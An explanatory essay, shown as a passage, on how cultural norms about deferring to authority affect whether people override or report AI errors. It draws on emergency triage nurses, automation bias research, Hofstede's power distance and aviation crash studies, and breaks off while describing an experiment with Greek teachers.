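# How cultural norms about challenging authority shape human oversight of AI

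## What is human oversight of AI, and what are norms about challenging authority?

Human oversight of AI means that people check an AI system's outputs and can override, question or report them. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on a scan is overseeing AI, and so is a hospital compliance officer who reads patients' complaints and orders the system to be retrained. Organisations want human oversight because AI systems make mistakes that their developers did not foresee. Some laws, including the EU's AI Act, also provide for it where the stakes are high.

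Norms about challenging authority are the expectations that people in a society, profession or workplace share about whether, when and how a junior may contradict someone of higher standing. A trainee who corrects the director in a meeting might earn some credit in one office but embarrass everybody present in another. Part of an overseer's job is to contradict, so these norms may affect how well people do it, and a form of oversight that works in one country might not work in another. Few researchers have studied this with AI, and much of the evidence comes from aircraft crews, hospital staff and experiments with older kinds of automation.

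*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which someone has the job of monitoring the system and intervening when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. A customer who happens to spot a chatbot's mistake is not an overseer under this definition. Interventions can range from correcting one output to halting a process, passing a case upwards or redesigning the system. Gaube, Langer and colleagues judge oversight as a whole by how much harm it prevents.

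### One nurse and one triage tool

In emergency departments, for example, triage nurses sort arriving patients by urgency, and in some hospitals an AI tool now suggests how urgent each case is. Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 162 triage nurses at nine Shanghai hospitals in the summer of 2025 for *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention*. The nurses all used the same tool, which takes the patient's vital signs from the hospital's information system, analyses the text of the complaint and recommends a level from I, the most urgent, to IV. The nurse can accept, question or override the recommendation, and makes the final decision.

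Suppose a man comes in with what he calls indigestion. His readings are normal and the tool recommends Level III, but the nurse sees that he is grey and sweating.

She has to notice that something is wrong, which requires information that doesn't come from the tool, here the sight of the patient, and time to take it in. Triage nurses in China have three to five minutes for each patient, according to the interview study *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*.

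Then she has to trust her own judgement over the tool's. Disagreement is routine. *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* covers Canadian and Australian studies in which AI recommendations matched expert nurses' assessments in 76% to 92% of cases. An expert nurse can therefore expect to disagree with such a tool about between one patient in twelve and one in four. Those figures do not show who was right, and at the triage desk she usually cannot find out in time.

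If the nurse trusts her own judgment, she overrides the tool and enters Level II, and the man sees a doctor sooner. This protects him, but the tool may misjudge the next grey and sweating man in the same way unless she also tells someone, which workplace researchers call speaking up. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which designers watch for patterns over many cases and recalibrate or retrain the system, and from oversight that enforces rules and contracts. A report from the triage desk is one way for the people who can fix the cause of an error to learn about it.

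Someone also has to take the report seriously. If a supervisor thanks the nurse and then forgets the matter, the tool stays as it was and the nurse learns that reporting achieves little. The steps can also come in a different order. An overseer without the authority to override the tool can only speak up, so the patient's safety depends from the start on whoever hears the report.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes four conditions for effective oversight, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) puts in everyday terms. The overseer needs the means to intervene (causal power), enough knowledge to recognise a risk (epistemic access), control of her own actions, which she could lose if exhausted or drunk (self-control), and the motivation to do the job properly (fitting intentions). In theory, the Shanghai nurse can meet all four, but she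 may still let Level III stand if correcting it would hurt her standing with her colleagues.

Jiang and colleagues adapted a measure of psychological safety, the belief that one can take risks in front of others. They asked nurses whether they could use the AI's recommendations, question them or report concerns about them without fear of blame. Nurses who felt safer had a more favourable attitude to the tool. The survey did not count overrides or reports, so it cannot show that nurses who feel safer catch more errors.

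### Deference to the machine and deference to people

The nurse may defer to the tool or to the people around it, such as the senior doctor, the head of nursing, or the hospital management that bought it. The effects look alike to an outside observer.

A nurse who defers to the tool treats its recommendation much as she would a senior colleague's. She checks less carefully for mistakes and gives up her own view sooner. *The Influence of Cultural Factors on Trust in Automation* (Chien, 2016), a dissertation on older automation, gives a reason to expect this in more hierarchical societies. People there expect those in authority to be competent and honest, so they monitor them less. They may also monitor an automated system less if it seems authoritative to them. This is an argument by analogy, and it depends on whether people place a machine in a hierarchy at all.

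A nurse who defers to people may think that Level III is wrong but leave it because management has told staff to follow the system, her supervisor reads the log of overrides, or a report would embarrass the doctor who championed the purchase. The fears that Jiang and colleagues asked about, of blame, punishment and a poor professional reputation, also concern how other people might react.

Deference to people can also lead a nurse to reject an AI tool's advice. If the consultant on duty thinks little of the tool, a deferential nurse will override it readily, including when it is right. Whether deferential people follow AI therefore depends on whom they defer to and what that person wants.

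Practice at spotting the tool's typical errors may help a nurse who trusts it too readily, but won't help one who already sees the error and is afraid to say so.

### Automation bias, over-reliance and under-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms, in which people either overlook a problem because the system did not flag it or act on wrong advice. Both are familiar from research on older automation in aviation and monitoring tasks. Users may miss the signs of an error or assume the system is more capable than they are. There is also evidence of the bias with AI, including in medical diagnosis, though its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

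Automation bias is a tendency. Its result in a particular case has a separate name. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental studies of people deciding with AI advice, use over-reliance for accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance for rejecting correct advice. Reliance is appropriate when a person can tell good advice from bad and acts on the difference. With the nurse and her tool there are four possibilities:

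| | Nurse follows the recommendation | Nurse rejects the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool is right** | Appropriate reliance: the patient gets the right level | Under-reliance: a wrong level replaces a right one |
| **Tool is wrong** | Over-reliance: the error reaches the patient | Appropriate override: the nurse catches the error, and the patient benefits if her own choice is better |

The number of overrides alone is a poor measure of oversight. Suppose a triage tool assigns the right urgency level to 90 of 100 patients. A nurse who always follows it lets all 10 errors through. A second nurse overrides it 20 times and corrects 8 of the 10 errors, but in the other 12 cases she replaces a right level with a wrong one. This leaves 14 errors, four more than if she had always followed the tool. She may still be the better overseer, because seeing a healthy patient too early usually does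 less harm than leaving a heart attack patient waiting. Without knowing when the tool was right, we can't tell whether a group of nurses who override it less than another group are failing to catch errors or leaving correct recommendations alone.

Raees and Papangelis also distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is observable behaviour. Someone may distrust a system and have to rely on it anyway. The distinction matters for deference because people can over-rely on a tool they don't believe in, as the nurse does when she follows Level III against her own judgement to keep the peace with her supervisor. Her case is hardly automation bias, since she did check. A questionnaire about trust in the tool would not detect her over-reliance.

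### How researchers measure deference

The usual measure is power distance, the extent to which the less powerful members of a group accept and expect power to be divided unequally. The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede made the term famous, but he took it from a colleague, Mauk Mulder. Stępień and Dudek (2021), in *Toward the Three-Level Power Distance Concept*, point out that Mulder used it to mean the inequality of power between two individuals in the same social system, which either might try to widen or narrow. Hofstede used it instead to describe a lasting characteristic of countries.

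He did so with surveys of employees of the computer company IBM from 1967 to 1973, comparing people in similar jobs in different countries. He used their answers to three questions: how often, in their experience, employees were afraid to disagree with their managers; whether they saw their own boss as autocratic or paternalistic; and whether they would prefer a boss of that kind to one who consulted them. For each country, he took the average answer to the first question and percentages for the other two, multiplied each by a fixed number, added or subtracted the results, and added a constant.

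The United States scored 40, Taiwan 58 and Turkey 66. LibreTexts' *Hofstede’s dimensions of culture theory* reproduces the full list, in which Austria is lowest at 11 and Malaysia highest at 104. Malaysia's score exceeds 100 because Hofstede added the country after he had fixed the formula. The scores have meaning only in comparison with each other and are not percentages. They also do not divide neatly into East and West. France, at 68, scores higher than South Korea, at 60, and Japan, at 54.

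All three questions are about a boss and nothing in the index is about machines, so using it to predict behaviour towards AI assumes that attitudes towards bosses carry over. *Dimension data matrix*, the data page on Hofstede's website, advises readers to take the scores with a grain of salt and reports that he liked to say "dimensions do not exist". His critics go further, objecting both to his method and to the idea of explaining people's behaviour by their national culture.

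A second approach measures each person's attitude. *Questioning Racial and Gender Bias in AI-based Recommendations* (Gupta, Parra and Dennehy, 2021) used six statements from an existing questionnaire, including "Employees should not question their manager's decisions" and "Managers should make most decisions without consulting subordinates." The more strongly respondents agree, the higher their individual power distance. Researchers measure individuals because a national average doesn't describe any particular person. Concluding that a particular Turkish nurse is deferential because Turkey scores 66 would be an example of what statisticians call the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that a group's average applies to its individual members.

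The two approaches can disagree badly, as Chien's data show. He gave a questionnaire of this kind to 120 students in each of three countries, and on a scale from 1 to 5 the Taiwanese averaged 1.96, the Americans 1.73 and the Turks 1.56. The Turkish students scored lowest even though Turkey has the highest country score of the three. Chien suggests that the mismatch comes from differences in age, education and sex between students in the 2010s and IBM staff of around 1970. Whatever the cause, an experiment that used country scores to label these students "high power distance" or "low power distance" would have ranked the Turks above the Americans, the reverse of their own answers.

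Cultural tightness is how strong a society's norms are and how strictly it punishes people who break them. It differs from power distance because a tight society could, in principle, have a strict norm in favour of speaking up. Face is the public regard that a person wants to keep and that open correction can damage. According to Chien, a person's sense of worth in East Asian societies depends heavily on the views of others, so a correction in front of colleagues can hurt both the person corrected and the person who corrects them.

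### A prediction that evidence could refute

Gupta and colleagues tested one version of the idea that deference makes people less willing to challenge AI. They asked 387 Americans to imagine that an automated system had treated them better than a friend of another race or sex, for instance by offering the friend a loan at a higher interest rate, and to say how likely they were to question it. The researchers expected people with higher power distance to question the system less, but found no significant effect for either racial or gender bias. The respondents were imagining themselves as customers, with no duty to check the system and no superior to offend, so the nurse's situation remains largely untested.

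The hypothesis about overseers is that, among people who do the same task with the same AI system, those who defer more strongly to authority will question, override and report fewer of its wrong outputs.

A fair test needs to mix outputs the researcher knows are wrong with outputs that are right, because fewer overrides of the right ones would be an improvement. It needs to measure deference in the participants themselves. It should also establish whether they noticed the error, since failing to challenge an error they missed isn't evidence of deference. And it has to count overrides, questions and reports separately, because a nurse may change Level III to Level II every time without telling anyone.

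## What has aviation learned about juniors who do not correct their seniors?

Airlines have spent more than forty years trying to get junior pilots to correct their captains. The captain commands the aircraft, and the first officer, or co-pilot, can also fly it. Older aircraft also carried a flight engineer, who monitored the fuel and engines. Cockpit voice recorders preserve what crews said before a crash, so researchers know more about juniors and seniors in cockpits than in most workplaces. Their research is about people correcting other people, and nearly all of it predates today's AI.

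### How crew resource management began

On 28 December 1978, United Airlines Flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while the captain dealt with a landing gear fault. The first officer and the flight engineer both mentioned the falling fuel level, but neither told him bluntly that they had to land. The engines failed and the aircraft crashed short of the airport, killing ten people. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed the captain for not responding to the low fuel level or to his crew's remarks about it. It also faulted the two juniors for either not grasping the urgency or not getting it across to him.

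Around the same time, NASA researchers found that pilot error played a part in most air crashes. *Culture, Error, and Crew Resource Management*, a chapter by Helmreich, Wilhelm and colleagues from about 1999, traces the first training courses to this finding. Airlines introduced the courses in the early 1980s as cockpit resource management, later renamed crew resource management (CRM).

Crew resource management (CRM) teaches captains to brief their crews, invite corrections and act on them. It teaches juniors to state a concern clearly and press it if nothing happens. Crew members also practise checking each other's actions. On one flight, a first officer typed a wrong waypoint into the navigation computer before departure, and the crew caught it at the cross-check. Routine checks like this may suit a deferential junior, who can correct the captain just by following the procedure.

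The early courses worked with American and other Western pilots, though not all of them accepted the training. Helmreich and colleagues saw the courses lose effect when airlines gave them unchanged to non-Western crews, but they give no figures for the decline. They looked for an explanation in a survey of pilots from 22 countries. Pilots in Morocco, the Philippines, Taiwan and Brazil most readily accepted an autocratic captain, while those in Ireland, Denmark, Norway and the United States were among the least willing. Pilots from high power distance cultures also relied more on automation. Where crews expect the captain to decide alone, a first officer trained to be assertive has to break a norm that the captain probably holds too.

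National culture is only part of the explanation. The courses, which trainers had written for pilots, also lost effect with flight attendants, maintenance workers and nuclear plant staff. Pilots do not always share their compatriots' attitudes either. Malaysia ranks first on Hofstede's index, but Malaysian pilots ranked eighth among the 22 groups. Employers also differ. At one airline, 68% of pilots believed the company would act on their safety suggestions, compared with 19% at another.

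### Air India Express 812

Early on the morning of 22 May 2010, an Air India Express Boeing 737 from Dubai was approaching Mangalore, in south-west India. Mangalore's runway lies on a hilltop with steep drops around it, so the airline allowed only captains to land there. The official inquiry, *Report on Accident to Air India Express Boeing 737-800 Aircraft VT-AXV* (Gokhale, 2010), gives an unusually full account of the accident. Captain Zlatko Glusica had more than 10,000 hours in command and had landed at Mangalore 16 times. First Officer H. S. Ahluwalia had flown there as co-pilot on 66 flights.

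Glusica slept through much of the journey. The two men did not speak to each other for the first hour and 40 minutes of the recording. The local radar was out of order, so controllers let the aircraft descend later than usual, and the pilots did not adjust their plan. They reached the final approach at almost twice the normal height. The airline's rules required them to "go around", which means to abandon the landing, climb away and try again.

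Ahluwalia said they were too high. About 50 seconds before touchdown he asked "Go around?" in what Gokhale calls a mild querying tone. Glusica steepened the descent instead. Thirteen seconds later Ahluwalia called for a go-around again and added that the approach was unstabilised. When the control tower asked whether the aircraft was properly lined up, Glusica pressed Ahluwalia to answer yes, although it was not. Ahluwalia's third call, "Go around, Captain", came about three seconds before the wheels touched. The aircraft settled about 5,200 feet along the 8,033-foot runway. Glusica braked, then tried to take off again, which Boeing's procedures forbid at that stage. The aircraft ran off the end into a gorge, and 158 of the 166 people on board died.

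Gokhale named Glusica's failure to abandon the landing as the direct cause. He also described a very steep authority gradient between an assertive captain and a "submissive" first officer who wanted to avoid conflict. Some colleagues remembered Glusica as friendly but said he tended to think he was always right. Ahluwalia, however, was known as a stickler for the rules and had complained in writing about a foreign pilot, though the airline had not yet acted on the complaint.

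"Submissive" is a harsh word for Ahluwalia, who called three times for the correct action. Gokhale writes in one passage that Ahluwalia challenged none of the captain's errors, but Gokhale's own account of the flight contradicts this. Ahluwalia did not take the controls, however. Gokhale thought this was probably because the airline's instructions were unclear about whether a co-pilot could start a go-around himself.

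It is also doubtful that a blunter warning would have worked. The aircraft's automatic system repeatedly announced "Sink rate" and "Pull up" during the same approach, and Glusica ignored those warnings too. Gokhale suspected that he was still groggy from sleep and had fixed his attention on the runway. The inquiry suggests that the mix of cultures in the cockpit contributed, but gives little evidence for this. Glusica was Serbian and, according to The Hindu, a British national, so it isn't clear which country's norms he would have followed.

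### The dispute over Korean Air

Korean Air lost several aircraft in the 1980s and 1990s. In *Outliers* (2008), the journalist Malcolm Gladwell blamed Korean culture. He argued that Korean juniors owe their elders and superiors so much deference that they hint at a danger where an American would state it. His main example was Flight 801, which flew into a hill while approaching Guam in 1997, killing more than 220 of the 254 people on board. According to Gladwell, the first officer and flight engineer saw signs of danger more than 25 minutes before the crash but only hinted at them, and the captain was too tired to understand. He gave a similar explanation for the crash of Avianca 052, whose Colombian crew ran out of fuel near New York in 1990.

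*Culturalism, Gladwell, and Airplane Crashes* (2013), by the Korean blogger Ask Korean, replies to Gladwell in detail. It notes that three of the seven Korean Air losses he listed between 1978 and 1997 were attacks. Soviet fighters shot at two of the aircraft, and North Korean agents bombed the third. On Flight 801 the captain was 44 but the flight engineer was 58, and people in Korea respect age as well as rank. Both juniors had also graduated from the air force academy, a more prestigious route into flying than the captain's. About 90% of the cockpit conversation was in English, and the crew used Korean mostly for small talk. Gladwell wrote that the first officer could have saved the aircraft by seizing control six seconds before impact, but the NTSB had written only that the aircraft might have cleared the hill.

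The blogger also accused Gladwell of cutting the transcript. The New Inquiry's *according to Gladwell's own logic, why should we believe anything Gladwell says?* reproduces a passage in which the crew chat and chuckle between two remarks about the weather. Gladwell left out the lines between those remarks, so the first officer appears to sit in silence before giving a timid hint.

This weakens Gladwell's example more than his general claim. Pilots who use English terms can still phrase a warning too softly, and correction may be more awkward when the lower-ranked pilot is older. Gladwell replied, in a response published by Ask a Korean (2013), that cultural habits are worth understanding because people can change them. In a follow-up post, The Korean (2013) did not reject cultural explanations altogether, but asked that anyone who offers one know the culture well.

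Korean Air brought in David Greenberg, a former Delta Air Lines executive, who required pilots to speak English in the cockpit. Howard (2013), in *Could Malcolm Gladwell's Theory of Cockpit Culture Apply to Asiana Crash?*, adds that the reforms included English tests and training to voice concerns in plain language. He also quotes the pilot and writer Patrick Smith, who credits a costly overhaul of South Korea's whole civil aviation system for the improvement in safety and notes that a 2008 assessment ranked the country's airlines among the safest in the world.

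Because so much changed at once, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from juniors speaking more freely. If the blogger is right that pilots already spoke mostly English, the language rule may have contributed little. But Korean aviation became far safer in about a decade, and Korean attitudes to hierarchy probably did not change as much in that time. Even if deference contributed to the crashes, an airline could become safe without waiting for the national culture to change.

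### Do more deferential countries have more crashes?

If deference causes crashes, countries with higher power distance should have more crashes. Boeing reported such a pattern in 1993. *Culture and Plane Crashes* (Enomoto and Geisler, 2017) describes a later study by Soeters and Boer (2000), who compared aircraft losses per 10,000 flying hours in the air forces of 14 NATO countries. Air forces from countries with higher power distance lost more aircraft, and those from more individualistic countries lost fewer. The results were similar when Soeters and Boer accounted for the share of mechanical failures. Comparing allied air forces is fairer than comparing airlines from all over the world, but the study covered only 14, so differences in money or equipment could easily produce the same pattern.

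Enomoto and Geisler extended the comparison to 68 countries from 1970 to 2012. In their model, a first officer sees the captain make a mistake. Correcting him may save lives, and this benefit is the same everywhere, but it also has a "psychic cost", the discomfort of questioning a superior, which is higher in countries with higher power distance. First officers in those countries therefore say less, and more aircraft crash. The number of accidents in a country should then depend on its flights, crew skill, maintenance, runways, air traffic control, the weather, and how much first officers tell their captains.

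For most countries they had no data on crew skill, maintenance or airports, so they used income per head (GDP) to stand for all of these. Hofstede's power distance score stands for what the co-pilot tells the captain. With rounded figures, the equation that best fitted the data was:

accidents = −2.1 + 0.000005 × flights − 0.0006 × GDP per head + 2.98 × weather + 0.498 × power distance

The power distance coefficient of 0.498 is statistically significant at the 5% level. If two countries have the same number of flights, income and weather, but one scores 20 points higher on power distance, the model predicts about ten more accidents in that country over the 43 years. Power distance is a much weaker predictor than the number of flights. When Enomoto and Geisler put all the variables on a common scale, the coefficient was 0.98 for flights and only 0.06 for power distance, about the same as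 for income.

GDP is a poor proxy for infrastructure. Among the countries with available data, its correlation was 0.19 with years of schooling, 0.14 with investment in airports and 0.05 with spending on airport maintenance. A correlation of 0.14 means that GDP accounts for only about 2% of the variation in airport investment. The equation therefore barely controls for infrastructure, and part of the apparent effect of deference may come from bad runways or missing radar. It does not settle the objection Edwin Hutchins and colleagues raised in 2002, that poor countries may have more accidents because they cannot afford good aviation infrastructure.

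The equation also adds ten accidents for every twenty extra points of power distance, both for the United States, which had 298 million flights, and for Suriname, which had 117,000 flights and seven accidents in total. Accidents per flight would have been a better measure. The accident counts include military transports and corporate jets, while the flight counts cover only air carriers, so a country with a busy air force looks more dangerous than it is. 11 of the 68 countries share a single power distance score, because Hofstede scored the Arab countries as one group.

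Even a perfect regression of this kind could show that deferential countries have more accidents, but not that their first officers had kept quiet.

### What crews said before they crashed

Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, looked directly for silence among flight crews. They collected English-language transcripts of 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018, which involved airlines from 42 countries and killed 11,001 people. From these they took 14,128 turns by captains, first officers and flight engineers. A turn is everything one person says before somebody else speaks.

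Research assistants marked every turn in which the speaker raised a possible danger or expressed concern, leaving out routine checklist talk. They then scored how the others listened over the next three turns, giving −1 for disagreement, 0 for no response, 1 for verbal agreement and 2 for immediate action. In a test on two transcripts, agreement between coders on what counted as speaking up was 0.62, where 1 would be perfect. Noort and colleagues could not find out where each pilot came from. They gave every crew the Hofstede score of the country where the airline was registered, so Glusica would count as Indian.

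Crews spoke up about a danger in all but two of the accidents. A bomb destroyed Air India 182, one of the two exceptions, so its crew may have had no danger to report. On average, crews raised a danger in about 14% of their speaking turns.

The count of 170 flights does not mean that a junior corrected the captain on each one. It includes dangers that captains raised, and dangers that did not cause the crash. The remark could also come too late. On United 173, the first officer said "We can't make anything", and the captain immediately told him to declare an emergency, but the engines were already failing. Noort and colleagues use this exchange as their example of the top score for listening, although the crew's earlier failure to get through to the captain had helped cause the crash.

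In crews from countries with higher power distance, juniors raised dangers less often and captains raised them more often, so crews did not simply raise fewer dangers overall. With a 50-point increase in power distance, the odds that a junior's speaking turn raised a danger were lower by a factor of about 1.5, while a captain's odds were higher by a factor of about 1.35. If a junior at a low-scoring airline raised a danger in 14 of every 100 turns, a junior at an airline 50 points higher would do so in about 10. This is the most direct evidence that deference affects what juniors say in real danger. The effect is moderate, and juniors in the most hierarchical settings still spoke up.

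In the curve Noort and colleagues fitted for the whole crew, speaking up peaks at about 18% of turns near a score of 33, drops to about 11% near 68 and then climbs again, so it does not fall steadily either. The total amount of speaking up is therefore a poor guide to how deferential a crew is.

Crews whose members listened badly also spoke up less, but the relationship was weak. Listening accounted for about 4% of the variation between transcripts in how much crews spoke up, and about 4.5% for juniors alone. Noort and colleagues take this to mean that people who are ignored raise fewer concerns afterwards. That is plausible, but they compared averages for whole transcripts, which cannot show whether the poor listening came first.

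On Kalitta 808, the flight engineer warned twice that the aircraft was losing speed while the captain was looking for a strobe light on the ground, and the aircraft stalled. In 33 of the accidents, crew members repeatedly ignored or dismissed warnings, in one case 33 times. In 82 others, the crew always listened well but the aircraft still crashed. On SAS 751, the crew understood from the first officer's warnings that the engines were failing, but ice had already damaged them beyond repair.

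Noort and colleagues found almost no relationship between power distance and how well crews listened to juniors (a correlation of −0.04), although they had expected captains from hierarchical countries to listen least. Juniors in these countries spoke up less even though their captains, as far as the transcripts show, were no more likely to dismiss them. Perhaps the juniors expected a bad reaction that would not have come. If so, it would help for captains to show in advance that they want to hear bad news.

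Over the decades, crews raised dangers in a smaller share of their speaking turns, although crew resource management (CRM) should have led them to speak up more. Listening improved over the same period. Both changes appeared only where power distance was low. Noort and colleagues suggest that crews had less need to repeat a warning once their colleagues listened to it, and that airlines had not adapted CRM well enough to more hierarchical settings. The second suggestion fits what Helmreich and colleagues had noticed twenty years earlier.

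Other explanations are possible. Cockpit recorders once kept the last 30 minutes of a flight and now keep two hours, so newer transcripts may contain more ordinary conversation, which would lower the share even if crews raised as many dangers. Noort and colleagues also used 1981 as the starting date of CRM for every airline, so anything else that changed after that year would look like an effect of training. They report that crews listened to juniors less than to captains and that listening improved after 1981, but the F values they print for these two results are too small to be statistically significant, so these statistics need checking.

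#### A sample made only of accidents

The transcripts all come from flights that went wrong. When a first officer speaks up and the captain abandons the landing, goes around and lands safely, no investigator publishes a transcript. The transcripts can therefore refute the idea that crashes happen only when crews keep silent, but they cannot show how much speaking up helps.

Suppose 10,000 crews get into serious danger. On 9,990 flights somebody speaks up, and 100 of these crash anyway. On the other ten nobody does, and two crash. Somebody spoke up before 100 of the 102 crashes, or 98%, which is close to what Noort and colleagues found. The silent crews were about 20 times as likely to crash, but a researcher with transcripts from only the 102 crashes could not know this.

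The same gap affects the comparison between countries. If speaking up saves more flights in some countries than in others, more of those countries' flights are missing from the sample, and the juniors who remain in it may not be typical. The recordings also don't show whether a silent junior was afraid to speak or had noticed nothing. Noort and colleagues acknowledge this and say that recordings of near misses and normal flights would help. Airlines guard those recordings closely.

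#### How airlines train mixed crews now

Noort and colleagues concluded that CRM should be tailored to high power distance settings, but many cockpits have crews from more than one culture. For *Cockpit Culture Clash*, Pierobon (2026) interviewed staff at Avion Express, an airline with pilots of around 50 nationalities. Antonio De Marchi, a CRM instructor, told him that training for mixed crews works best when it concentrates on behaviour an examiner can observe, rather than on what each culture is supposed to be like. Whether a first officer calls out an unstable approach is one example of such behaviour. Nathan Johnston of Air New Zealand said that few of its safety events had a multicultural element, and that most of those also had other important causes. These are practitioners' opinions, and Pierobon gives no figures comparing different kinds of training.

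### What carries over to a person checking an AI

Ahluwalia could either persuade the captain or take the controls from him. An overseer who can override an AI system doesn't need to persuade it. Fear of a superior's reaction explains much of the authority gradient in a cockpit. That fear has no direct equivalent when a person rejects a machine's output, because the machine has no feelings to hurt or rank to defend, and it won't hold the correction against that person when they are considered for promotion.

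The Shanghai triage nurse's formal role is closer to the captain's than to the first officer's, because she decides whether to follow the tool's advice. If she accepts a wrong recommendation because it seems authoritative, assertiveness training aimed at first officers won't help her much. She needs what CRM teaches captains, which is to compare advice with other information before acting on it.

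The cockpit evidence applies more directly to the people around the machine. An overseer who must ask a supervisor before rejecting an output, or who reports a recurring error to the manager who bought the system, is in much the same position as Ahluwalia. Noort and colleagues found that power distance reduces speaking up among juniors, which gives reason to expect fewer such reports in more hierarchical workplaces. Their results on listening suggest that a hospital that teaches nurses to report errors should also check what supervisors do with the reports.

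A nurse can be unsure of her powers in much the same way as Ahluwalia was. If a hospital tells nurses that they may override the tool "where appropriate" but questions every override afterwards, a nurse can't be sure that she is allowed to do it. With a clear rule, such as one that lets any nurse raise a patient's urgency without asking, she wouldn't have to work out how her superiors would react.

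The near-universal speaking up in the transcripts probably does not carry over to AI oversight. Noort and colleagues expected crews to speak up often because pilots who ignore a danger may die of it. An overseer who lets through an AI's wrong triage level or loan refusal is in no physical danger and may never learn of the mistake. She has less to gain from speaking up than a first officer does, so even mild pressure to defer could keep her quiet.

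## Do people treat a machine as a superior?

Pilots may defer to an autopilot if they think of it as a senior colleague, even though it can't punish them for overriding it. In the late 1990s, Helmreich and colleagues suggested that pilots in some cultures see the flight computer as a high-status "electronic crewmember" whom nobody should question. If so, norms about authority could weaken a person's oversight of a machine even when no boss is watching.

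### The electronic crew member

By the 1990s, a flight computer could guide an airliner such as the Boeing 757 along a programmed route from shortly after take-off until it had landed and slowed down. Pilots chose when to use the computer and when to fly by hand, and they had to notice when it did something they had not intended. They were overseeing automation, though an older kind that followed fixed rules.

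Sherman, Helmreich and Merritt (1997) surveyed 5,879 pilots in 12 nations. Pilots from countries with higher power distance liked automation more and were more likely to say they would use it under all circumstances. The differences between countries were larger than the researchers had expected.

Helmreich and colleagues later published two charts that covered more countries. One ranked countries by how readily their pilots accepted an autocratic captain, and the other by how much their pilots liked and relied on automation. Seventeen countries appear in both charts, and the correlation between their two rankings is about 0.76, where 1 would mean an identical order.

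Nearly all of that correlation comes from a split between two groups of countries. The United States, Australia, New Zealand, South Africa and six countries in Western Europe have the ten lowest scores both for power distance among pilots and for automation. The other seven countries (Cyprus, Malaysia, Mexico, South Korea, Brazil, Taiwan and the Philippines) score higher on both. The correlation is only about 0.18 within the group of ten and roughly zero within the group of seven. Swiss pilots, for example, accepted an autocratic captain more readily than most other Western pilots did, but they liked automation least of all. Any other difference between the two groups could therefore have produced the pattern.

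Airline policy is one possible explanation. *Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation*, an undated draft from the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins's laboratory in San Diego, sums up an older policy as "We bought it, you'll use it." According to the draft, several airlines had recently replaced this policy with one that let pilots choose how much automation to use. If airlines in Brazil or South Korea kept the older policy for longer, their pilots would have reported using automation more, whether or not they saw it as a superior.

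Respect for rules could have had a similar effect. In Helmreich and colleagues' own survey, pilots from Taiwan, South Korea and the Philippines believed most strongly that crews need written procedures for every situation and should never break the airline's rules. A pilot who leaves the autopilot on because the manual requires it is deferring to the airline.

*Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation* (Hutchins, Holder and Hayward, 1999) analysed questionnaires from 562 pilots who flew the Boeing 757 and 767 for a large American airline, and found that those with more experience of automation were more comfortable with it. A country whose airlines bought automated aircraft early might therefore have more enthusiastic pilots. Another problem, common to many international surveys, is that people in some countries agree more readily with whatever statement a questionnaire contains. The measures of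 power distance and of attitudes to automation came from the same questionnaire, so this habit could have raised both scores.

Even without these rival explanations, the survey would show only what pilots said, not whether Brazilian pilots were slower than Danish ones to disconnect an autopilot that was doing the wrong thing. Hutchins and colleagues also found reasons to doubt that answers about automation reflect what happens in the cockpit. Their pilots gave much the same answers as pilots at another American airline had given ten years earlier, despite having more than twice as much experience of the aircraft. In interviews for the later draft, pilots who had never flown an automated airliner had the same kinds of worries as those who had. The draft's explanation is that pilots answer from a shared stock of beliefs about automation, whatever their own experience.

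Some of those beliefs do concern authority. American pilots about to train on the Airbus A320 wondered whether they or the computer would be in charge. One spoke of "two pilots at the controls", and another did not want a computer interpreting what he did. They seem to have seen the computer as a rival, which gives some support to the view that pilots apply ideas about hierarchy to machines. Americans may resent a machine's authority where pilots elsewhere accept it. But the Americans also had a practical worry. One mentioned a crash at Roselawn, Indiana, in which, he said, the computer prevented the crew from lowering the flaps again. If the software blocks a command, a pilot can't override it, even if he doesn't respect its authority.

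### Expert, superior or tool

"High-status" can mean knowing more or having the right to decide. In a cockpit the two usually go together, and people infer one from the other. In an experiment reported in *Status and Cockpit Dynamics* (Milanovich, 1998), inexperienced pilots read about two crew members described in identical terms but expected the captain to be more skilled.

The difference matters when someone has to override a machine. If the Shanghai triage nurse regards her AI tool as an expert, she follows it because she thinks it is probably right. She should override it when she has information that it lacks, such as the sight of a grey and sweating patient, and she should trust it less after she has seen it make mistakes. She may still overestimate how good it is, and accurate information about its errors would help her avoid that.

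If she regards the tool as a superior, she follows it because she thinks the decision belongs to it. She may be certain that the patient needs Level II and still leave Level III in place, or look for a doctor who will approve the change. Better information about the tool's errors would not help her much, but a rule that gives her the final decision might.

She may also regard it as a tool, like a thermometer. Nobody feels rude rejecting a thermometer's reading, so norms about authority should hardly affect how she treats it. She may still not check it. People believe faulty thermometers because they are busy and most thermometers work. Over-reliance on a machine therefore doesn't by itself show that someone defers to it as they would to a person.

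Power distance should matter most for a nurse who sees the machine as a superior, because the questionnaires used to measure power distance are about bosses. Power distance could also affect how a nurse treats a machine she sees as an expert, if people in her society learn not to doubt those who know more. But deference to expertise is a different norm, and researchers would have to measure it separately.

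### Greek teachers and a mark of 5 out of 10

The most relevant experiment on AI compared a machine with an equal. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, recruited 1,339 working teachers across Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise in a subject close to their own, already marked 5 out of 10, and entered the mark they thought it deserved. A list showed which of the answer's five parts were correct, so the teacher could work out the fair mark by counting the correct parts.

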